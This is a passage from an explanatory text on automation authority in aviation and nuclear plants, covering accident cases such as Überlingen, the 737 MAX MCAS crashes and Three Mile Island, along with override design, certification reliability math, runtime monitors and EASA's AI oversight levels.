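According to Inagaki, pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. The system can occasionally give unnecessary advice, so they may disregard it if they are certain it is wrong. This gives them a chance to catch an error, but it also makes the other aircraft's safety depend on their judgement. Five seconds is the response time set by the procedure, and a designer would still need to know how many crews take longer.

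On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the system in the cargo aircraft told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

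The controller did not know what the two systems had advised. His instruction to descend would have been reasonable if the cargo aircraft had stayed level, but the automatic advice to the cargo crew made it dangerous. Later international rules made it clearer that pilots should follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. With only seconds left, the crews had no time to settle a disagreement between the controller and the system, so they needed to know beforehand which to follow.

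Airbus's later version, in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, removes the delay while a pilot takes over the controls. A crew could still overrule the advice, as the Russian crew did, but they no longer have to do anything to follow it, so a crew that freezes or reacts slowly will avoid the other aircraft.

A machine can also carry out part of an emergency action that a person has started. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was flying towards a mountain near Cali, in Colombia, when its ground warning sounded. The pilots pulled up at once with full power, but they had earlier extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, and forgot to retract them. The aircraft hit the mountain. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash. A pilot would hardly ever want full power and speed brakes together, so the computer could infer from the use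 of full power that the pilots wanted the brakes retracted.

### A landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin designed Autoland to land aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly them. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a business jet lost cabin pressure. The pilots stopped answering the radio nearly four hours before the jet crashed, so there was plenty of time to act, but nobody on board was able to.

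A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot does nothing for a set time or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length and weather, flies there and announces the emergency by radio. It then lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

Garmin Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a twin-engine aircraft with two pilots and no passengers that lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems took over automatically. Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

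Autoland broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated, but both were conscious. According to the operator, they chose to leave the system on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch the system off. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

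The pilots' choice may have been sensible, but the system had been justified by comparing it with having nobody able to fly the aircraft. On that assumption, Garmin and the regulators accepted lower reliability than for the automatic landing systems in airliners. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system crashes once in 1,000 landings. Passengers whose pilot is unconscious are much safer with it on. But if a conscious crew would crash only once in 10,000 similar emergencies, leaving it on makes a crash ten times as likely. In ice and cloud, with an unexplained fault, the crew's own risk of crashing might have been much higher, and the operator defends their decision on that basis.

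The design also made supervision difficult. The pilots could use only the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled Autoland, and the operator described the system as all-or-nothing. The Air Current found that the flight manual did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again.

Loss of cabin pressure was a good reason to start the descent without waiting for the pilots, because people can quickly lose consciousness at that height. It was a less reliable sign that they would still be unable to fly 15 minutes later. The system could have kept flying while checking with the pilots whether one of them could take over or use the radio. An emergency can justify the first automatic action but not necessarily all the later ones. The F-16's system, for example, returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe.

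### When urgency is enough

These machines all do a narrow job for which engineers know a safe action in advance, and they act on a trigger that a computer can measure. They still differ in how well they meet these conditions:

| Automatic action | Trigger | Why the action is usually safe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 pull-up | The predicted recovery path is about to meet the terrain | Climbing takes the aircraft away from the ground | Errors in the map or position |
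| Reactor shutdown | A measurement crosses a preset limit | It stops the chain reaction | The fuel still needs cooling |
| Stopping a take-off just below V1 | An engine failure alert | The aircraft can still stop on the runway | Other faults can look like an engine failure |
| Autopilot flies collision-avoidance advice | Another aircraft is dangerously close | The two systems choose compatible manoeuvres | The other crew may do something else |
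| Emergency landing | A button, an inactive pilot or lost cabin pressure | Landing is better than flying on without a pilot | The pilots may be able to fly |

The Countdown, with its 20-second veto, does not meet these conditions. If it predicts conflicts two minutes ahead, even the busy controller who needs 22 seconds has time to approve a turn. The 20-second deadline comes from the tool's design, so it cannot justify acting without her approval.

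A better design would ask for approval and wait as long as the traffic allowed. The decision is harder when there is only just enough time left for a slow controller and the pilot to complete the turn. Inagaki's analysis suggests that authority might then pass to the machine, but only if its action is likely to be safe. A turn away from one aircraft can lead towards another, and the tool may have no record of a descent that the controller has just cleared by radio. Unless its designers can show that it handles such cases, the tool should alert the controller and leave the last-second manoeuvre to the aircraft's own collision-avoidance systems.

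## Limiting the size of automatic actions and allowing override

The Countdown should not send a large turn without approval, but its designer could let it make small corrections on its own. If it could slow an aircraft by up to 10 knots, for no more than ten minutes and only once per flight, a mistaken correction would leave the aircraft at most about 1.7 nautical miles behind its planned position. That error is about a third of the 5-mile spacing the tool is meant to protect, and it would build up slowly enough for the controller to notice.

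Bounds like these are called *authority limits*. They can restrict an action's size, speed, frequency and duration, and leaving one out can make the others useless. If a fault made the tool slow the same aircraft six times in a row, the aircraft would lose 60 knots and fall 10 miles behind in ten minutes, even though each instruction stayed within the 10-knot limit.

Suppose one action can move something by at most *L*, at a rate *r*, and a person stops it after a time *t*. The action then moves it by

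min(*L*, *rt*)

which means whichever of the two is smaller. If the action can repeat *n* times and nobody undoes the earlier movements, the total can reach *n* times as much. A designer who assumes that people react quickly may examine only *rt* and never find out what happens at *L*.

Tight limits on size suit automatic actions that only need to be small. The F-16's automatic recovery has to pull hard to avoid the ground, so its designers restricted when it acts and for how long, rather than how hard it pulls.

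### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Limits can also apply to what the person does. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces, so they can keep the pilot from flying too fast, too steeply or too slowly. The pilot cannot exceed a *hard limit*. A *soft limit* resists the pilot's input, but the pilot can override it with deliberate effort.

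Airbus uses hard limits. Its *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) lists those that apply in "normal law", the flight computers' standard mode. The computers restrict speed, pitch, bank, structural load, and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

On one of these aircraft, the A350, the computers prevent banks steeper than 67 degrees and keep the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down (FAA, 2014). They also limit the load, but the FAA required that the pilot still be able to reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended, so that the protection left enough room to manoeuvre. A level turn at 67 degrees takes about 2.56 g, so the bank limit nearly coincides with the 2.5 g figure.

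Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 has soft limits. If the pilot rolls past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but she can keep rolling by pushing harder. Evans (1999) explains in *Safety in Avionics* that the pilot can also pull more than 2.5 g, and that one guarded switch gives her direct control of the aircraft. Airbus had no such switch.

Evans reports an argument between Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for a pilots' union, and John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington. Rogers pointed out that engineers build airliners with a 50% margin above the 2.5 g design load, so the structure should survive nearly 3.8 g. He thought a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use that margin, and suggested a button that would add half a g with each press.

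Lauber replied that an extra half g could push an aircraft that was close to stalling into a full stall, and that Airbus had no data for training pilots to use such a button. He also argued that hard limits let ordinary pilots get the most out of the aircraft without fear of breaking it. The FAA accepted a version of this argument in 2014, saying that pilots might feel freer to use the stick fully if they knew the system protected the structure. But it acknowledged that some pilots had become used to having spare capacity for emergencies.

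Part of the disagreement depends on speed. The most load a wing can produce before it stalls is roughly

*n* = (*v* / *v*ₛ)²

where *v* is the aircraft's speed and *v*ₛ is its stalling speed in level flight. Reaching 2.5 g takes about 1.6 times the stalling speed. An airliner on approach flies at about 1.3 times its stalling speed, so it would stall at about 1.7 g, well before the load limit mattered. Stall protection helps more there. According to Evans, if an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back to avoid the ground, the computers hold the best angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust.

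Rogers has a stronger case at high speed. A pull-up at 2.5 g takes about 2.7 times as much height as one at 5 g, by the formula used earlier for the F-16.

Both men cited a 1985 incident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings level until it reached the limit of its control authority and disconnected. The aircraft then rolled over and fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about 5 g and tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco.

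Supporters of soft limits argue that the crew survived because they could exceed the design load. Lauber thought an Airbus would have descended to keep its speed and never fallen out of control. Both claims are hard to test. The crew levelled out with 9,000 feet to spare, so a gentler pull might also have worked, but it would have used more height.

Olson cites a different case against hard limits, the 1988 crash of an A320 in France during a low, slow pass at an air show. He blames the pilot's inability to understand and override the aircraft's limits. But the French investigators blamed the low height, the low speed and the late use of engine power. At that speed, raising the nose further would probably have stalled the wing, so the crash is weak evidence for soft limits.

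Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents are 89% rarer in the newest generations of airliners with this kind of protection. It names the 777 and 787 among the aircraft that have it, so the figure seems to include aircraft with soft limits. Newer aircraft also have better displays and engines, which may explain some of the difference. *SE040*, an aviation safety recommendation, calls for protection in new designs and allows either kind of limit. Protection probably helps, but nobody has shown that hard limits save more lives than soft ones.

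### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing countered this with MCAS, a system it left out of the pilots' manual. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted without the pilot's approval, but only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

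Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for low-speed flight, where the tail has less effect. The system could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it, with no limit on repetitions.

It also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Code7700, a website for pilots, notes that older systems that push the nose down to prevent a stall usually need two sensors to agree. If they disagree, the system only alerts the pilot.

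Boeing's engineers assessed the effect of a single false activation lasting three seconds, which moved the stabiliser by up to 0.81 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). At that rate, 0.27 degrees per second, reaching the full 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. In the formula, Boeing had assessed *rt* with a *t* of three seconds, but not *L* or *n*.

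The three seconds came from FAA guidance on how quickly pilots respond. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing rated a false activation "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full movement or repeated activations in a simulator.

Repeated activations add up even when pilots partly reverse each one. If a pilot reverses *c* degrees after each full activation, then after *n* activations the stabiliser is *n*(2.5 − *c*) degrees from where it started. With a reversal of 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place after five activations, even though the pilot may seem to be coping. AirInsight quotes the investigators' finding that repeated activations could drive the stabiliser to its physical limit, and that the force needed on the control column could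 keep rising.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how one crew survived this. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with a faulty reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off to landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain worked out that his own instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit then warned that the aircraft was diving.

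After the automatic system had pushed the nose down three times, the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which he had a checklist, and used two switches to cut off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, and the nose-down movements returned almost at once. He cut the motor off again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

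The override worked, but only after the crew had recognised a fault in a system they didn't know existed. The captain did not tell the engineers that he had used the switches. The next day, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with another crew, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The new captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

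On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX had a false angle-of-attack reading just after leaving Addis Ababa. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the cut-off switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but these also disabled the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser. The aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual backup wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

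Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In November 2020, the FAA allowed it to fly again with these changes to MCAS:

| | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to act | One sensor | Both sensors, and MCAS stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Repetition | Any number of activations | One activation each time the angle of attack gets too high |
| Total movement | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with no overall limit | Never more than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column |

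The redesigned MCAS still acts without pilot approval, but it is more limited in what it can do. Boeing also had to make the two flight computers check each other, and pilots now train for MCAS faults in a simulator.

KNKT also criticised the airline's maintenance, a firm that had worked on the faulty sensor, and the pilots' handling of the emergency. If MCAS had been tightly limited, those mistakes would probably have been survivable, because the pilots could have kept the nose up by pulling on the column.

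### Protection that acts on false data

Pilots cannot overrule a hard limit, so its reliability depends on the data it uses. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes. The flight computers misread some of these as a dangerously high angle of attack and pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped about 650 feet, and the captain's first pull on the stick seemed to have no effect. A few minutes later, it dropped another 400 feet.

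The dives threw passengers and crew against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

Unlike MCAS, this system already compared three sensors. If one reading suddenly departed from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Australian investigators found that if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as that period ended, the computers could accept it as real. Airbus rewrote the method, although the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours without another such accident.

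Comparing sensors also fails if most of them are wrong in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the readings from the two frozen sensors and rejected those from the working one. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent, and they had to keep pulling on the stick to hold altitude. They later switched off one of the air-data units, which took the computers out of normal law and ended the problem.

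So Airbus pilots could get around the hard limit, but only indirectly. After the incident, European regulators required the flight manual to include a procedure for doing this.

### The A320 software withdrawal of 2025

In October 2025 a different kind of fault affected a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the investigators' summary on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that collects US accident records, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

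The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the drop probably happened as control switched between two computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before carrying passengers again, and for about two-thirds of the aircraft this mostly meant going back to the previous software, industry sources told RNZ (2025).

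About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed fixing by 1 December (Airbus, 2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, about 550 of which might need the work.

Regulators acted because the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026). The directive, which replaced the European emergency order in July, still bans the withdrawn software version but allows later ones. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the withdrawn version was meant to help prevent loss of control.

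The cause is still uncertain. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a Space.com article reporting that solar radiation levels were unremarkable that day. A single high-energy particle from elsewhere in space can also flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that the new software added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, though he calls this a guess. When he worked on landing-gear software for the A380, his team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another.

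### Three Mile Island

In all these cases the machine was wrong and people needed to override it, but at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators stopped an automatic action that was correct.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let out pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal to open.

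About two minutes after the accident began, emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, so they concluded that the system had too much water. Within about three minutes they had turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

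The level was rising because of the leak. As the pressure fell, water in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the tank. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators could easily turn off the pumps, and they had a reason that made sense to them. Making the switch harder to reach would not have corrected the misleading light. After the accident, US regulators told similar plants to leave emergency injection running until instrument readings met set conditions, such as a coolant temperature at least 50°F below the boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they had to check those readings first.

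### How easy an override should be

The approval calculation can help with this choice. As before, *p* is the machine's error rate and *C* is the cost of an error. This time *d* is the share of wrong actions that the operator overrides, *f* is the share of right actions that she overrides by mistake, and *M* is the cost of each such mistake. An override does more good than harm when

*M* / *C* < *pd* / [(1 − *p*)*f*]

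Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 actions, and the operator overrides 60% of its wrong actions and 1% of its right ones. Only about one override in 18 then stops a wrong action. The override is still worth having if mistakenly stopping a right action does less than about 6% as much harm as a wrong action.

A more deliberate override, such as one that needs a second step, should reduce mistakes. If *f* falls to 0.1% and *d* falls only to 50%, the override is worth having as long as *M* is less than about half of *C*. But the extra step takes time, and in a fast emergency it could reduce *d* to well below 50%.

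| Automatic action | If the machine acts wrongly | If a person wrongly stops it | Suitable override |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS lowers the nose | The aircraft may dive | The aircraft handles less well near a stall | Easy |
| Emergency cooling starts | Usually little harm at first | The core may melt | Possible only when set readings allow it |
| Control rods shut down a reactor | Lost production and some strain on the plant | The reactor may overheat | None until the shutdown is complete |

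American nuclear standards follow the last row. Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion, and an operator must then take a separate, deliberate step to return the plant to normal operation.

A 2003 FAA design standard says automation should not be able to veto a user's actions without giving her a way to overrule it, unless she has too little time to decide. The reason it gives is that the situation may not fit any of the options the automation allows. This is a sensible default, but there are good exceptions besides lack of time. The operators at Three Mile Island had several minutes to decide and still reached the wrong conclusion.

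Preventing operators from overriding an automatic action makes sense only if stopping the action is much more dangerous than letting it finish, and if the designer has good evidence that the operator won't have information the machine lacks. A reactor shutdown meets both conditions. Airbus's stall protection meets the first as long as its data are right, but not the second, because the Qantas and Lufthansa pilots could tell that the machine was wrong. Hard limits like this therefore need a deliberate override that crews know about and practise.

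### A design checklist

1. *Base any action with large authority on independent sensors.* Two sensors that can freeze in the same weather are not fully independent. The designer also has to choose what happens when they disagree. For MCAS, doing nothing is the safer choice, but a reactor should shut down if it can no longer trust its readings. The Countdown could compare the radar track with the position that the aircraft itself reports, and send nothing if the two differ.

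2. *Keep the total effect small enough for a person to counter physically.* Testers should try the largest action the machine can take, repeated as often as the software allows, with an operator who reacts slowly. If she can't hold the system steady, the limit is too loose.

3. *Provide one clear way to disconnect.* It should work in every mode and leave the person's own controls working. In the A300 that crashed at Nagoya, the pilots pushed against the autopilot, but Olson notes that the design did not let them override it that way. People under stress will usually push against a machine before they look for a switch, so pushing hard enough should disconnect it. Evans describes a regional jet on which one button on the control column disables the autopilot, the automatic stall recovery and the electric trim together.

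4. *Announce what the machine is doing and how close it is to its limit.* The China Airlines autopilot kept correcting until it had no authority left, then gave the crew an aircraft that was about to roll over. A warning at, say, half of its authority would have given them time to act. The warning also has to work on every aircraft. The 737 MAX had a light to show that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only if the airline had bought a separate option, which Lion Air had not.

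5. *Make the system safe after disconnection.* In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers left normal law, which removed the stall protection. The surprised crew pulled the nose up and stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Timing matters as well: in 2026 the FAA began investigating a fault that could switch off the flight guidance in some 737 MAX aircraft during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Where possible, the machine should hold a steady state until a person confirms that she has control. If a controller disconnects the Countdown, it should cancel any turns it has not yet sent, list the ones it has, and leave each aircraft on its last confirmed instruction.

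## Showing reliability and getting approval in aviation

A designer who has limited an automatic action and given people a way to override it still has to convince a regulator that the system will rarely fail. For an airliner, how rarely depends on what the failure would do. The main rule has the number 25.1309 in both American and European regulations, and the guidance that goes with it sets roughly these limits:

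| Rating | What the failure does | Most often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Gives the crew slightly more work | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Gives the crew much more work, or perhaps injures someone | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Seriously injures or kills a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Kills many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

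The last figure came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, without counting, that an airliner might have about 100 different failures that could each destroy it, so they allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

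The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### Credit for the pilots

A failure's rating depends partly on how the pilots respond. The guidance lets a designer assume the pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the problem, if the response needs no exceptional skill or strength, and if it doesn't keep them from other safety tasks. This assumption can change a rating from catastrophic to major, which allows the failure to happen 10,000 times as often. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond this way.

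Suppose an automatic system makes a dangerous error at a rate *λ* per flight hour, and the pilots fail to recover with probability *q*. The catastrophe rate is then *λq*. To keep it at one in a billion, the designer needs one of these combinations:

| Pilots fail to recover | The system may go wrong at most |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | Once in 100 million hours |
| 1 time in 100 | Once in 10 million hours |
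| 1 time in 1,000 | Once in a million hours |
| 1 time in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 hours |

A system that goes wrong as often as the "major" rating allows therefore needs pilots who recover 9,999 times out of 10,000. The guidance does not ask designers to estimate *q*, because regulators consider it infeasible to quantify crew error. They accept or reject the assumed response as a whole, so in effect *q* is either 0 or 1. This is hard to reconcile with experiments such as Olson and Sarter's, in which airline pilots often failed to notice what the automation was doing.

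Rule 25.1329 requires a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot. Since 2006, the American version has also required that pushing against the autopilot must not create a hazard, as it did at Nagoya. When testers simulate an autopilot fault, under the guidance the pilot waits after recognising it before starting to recover, for three seconds in cruise and one second during manoeuvres.

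If a fault rolls the aircraft by 5 degrees a second, and the pilot recognises it after 2 seconds and waits another 3 before acting, she starts her recovery at a bank of 25 degrees. If a distraction delays her by 10 more seconds, the bank reaches 75 degrees. The three-second wait makes some allowance for slow reactions, but a test pilot knows that a fault is coming, and a single figure doesn't show how long the slowest pilots take to react.

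### Why testing is not enough

A designer might hope to skip these assumptions and test the system until its reliability is beyond doubt. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

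In flight tests, the F-16's ground-avoidance system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.18% per pull-up, or one in 557. That is very good for a system that acts when the pilot is about to hit the ground. But this bound assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Engineers choose test manoeuvres for their own reasons, so the true bound is less certain.

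To show a failure rate of at most one in a billion hours, the same formula requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 800 years to accumulate those hours.

Even the record of a large fleet falls far short of showing that a system meets the catastrophic limit. The A330 and A340 flew more than 28 million hours with only one accident like the Qantas dives. With one failure instead of none, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7 / *n*, or one in 6 million hours, which is about 170 times the limit.

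A long record also says less about the future than people tend to expect. If an engineer starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 10,000 without one is only 50%. Anyone assessing the system can be more confident if they have other good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but then their confidence comes mostly from those reasons. A software update can also introduce faults that the earlier hours could not have revealed.

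Testing is more useful where the target is less strict. Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that fewer than one in 100,000 turns proposed by the Countdown is dangerous. The designer could run the tool in a working control centre without connecting it to the data link, and have experts check the turns it would have sent. At 1,000 turns a day, 300,000 turns would take 300 days. That is slow but possible, although it wouldn't show how controllers behave once the turns are actually sent.

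Software that learns from examples raises a further problem because engineers cannot trace its behaviour back to rules someone wrote. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can show that a neural network is correct for every possible input.

### What regulators rely on instead

Regulators cannot measure such low failure rates, so they judge how engineers built the software, an approach called *design assurance*. The main industry standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. At Level A, engineers must trace every requirement to code and back, and people who did not write the code must check much of the work.

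Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software acts when the angle is high and the flaps are up, this takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with ten conditions takes at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

These methods do not produce a failure rate, and regulators do not claim that they do. The methods also cannot detect mistakes in the requirements. MCAS relied on one sensor because its designers specified it that way, so code that followed the specification perfectly would still have pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading.

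Designers can also add a backup that works differently from the main system. The A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, from different makers and with different software, and either kind can keep the aircraft under control. The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three different processors.

If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, almost always from a shared cause. That rate is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

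Different programmers make some of the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a program from the same specification. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, often because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult part of the problem.

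A third method is to put a simple monitor in charge of complex software. The monitor checks a few measurable limits. If the complex software is about to break one, the monitor disconnects it and hands control to a simple, well-understood program. The monitor has to act early enough for that program to recover the aircraft, as the F-16 system does when it takes over from a pilot.

Using a monitor to catch the complex software's errors makes evidence of reliability much easier to collect. If the software goes wrong once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those errors, an error will go undetected once in a billion hours. About 30,000 hours without a failure would support the software's error rate, and ten test aircraft could fly that in a year. The monitor's miss rate is still far too small to test, but its code may be short enough for engineers to analyse completely.

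A monitor can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down, using only the data it has. A monitor attached to the Countdown could block turns into closed airspace or towards other traffic. But if the controller had forgotten to enter a descent, the monitor would allow the tool's bad turn.

For small neural networks, mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. Researchers have built neural-network versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early versions. One was that the network never treats the situation as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Such a proof covers every input in the stated range, which no test can do, but only for the properties that someone thought to check.

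### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, is writing separate guidance for systems that use artificial intelligence. It sorts them into four levels, which EASA (2026) summarised for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. The sub-levels in the table come mostly from a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
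|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A: augmentation | Helps the person take in information | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2A: cooperation | Can choose and carry out actions to help the person reach a goal | Oversees it fully and can override it at any time |
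| 2B: collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal, and can also choose and carry out actions | Oversees it fully and can override it at any time |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors it remotely |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

Automatic action begins at Level 2A. The person remains accountable for the operation at both Level 2 sub-levels. EASA's 2024 paper left open who would be accountable at Level 3.

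Of the three invented conflict tools, the Adviser would be at Level 1B if it used AI. The Countdown would be at Level 2, and so would the Messenger, even though the controller chooses every turn it sends. Level 2 does not distinguish between approval and veto, the difference that matters most to a busy controller. The requirement for full oversight partly makes up for this, because a regulator could reasonably conclude that a controller who needs 22 seconds to check a turn does not have full oversight of a tool that allows her 20. EASA warned in September that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

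The levels apply only to AI, which EASA defines broadly to include machine learning and systems that reason from stored knowledge. They do not cover conventional software with fixed, hand-written rules, however much authority it has, so MCAS would not have had a level.

The levels also don't measure danger. A Level 1 system that gives bad advice during a landing could do more harm than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin lights. EASA accounts for danger separately, with an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could cause. According to the 2024 paper, EASA will at first refuse machine learning in parts that need either of the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. The limit is stricter for software that learns from unlabelled data.

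Designers of conventional systems can sometimes get a lower assurance level for one part because another part backs it up. The 2024 paper rules this out for learned parts. So a simple monitor may be a good way to contain a neural network, but adding one doesn't yet allow the network to be used in the most critical functions.

### What is still only proposed

The guidance for Level 3 is the least settled. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. This is the first version to cover Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge.

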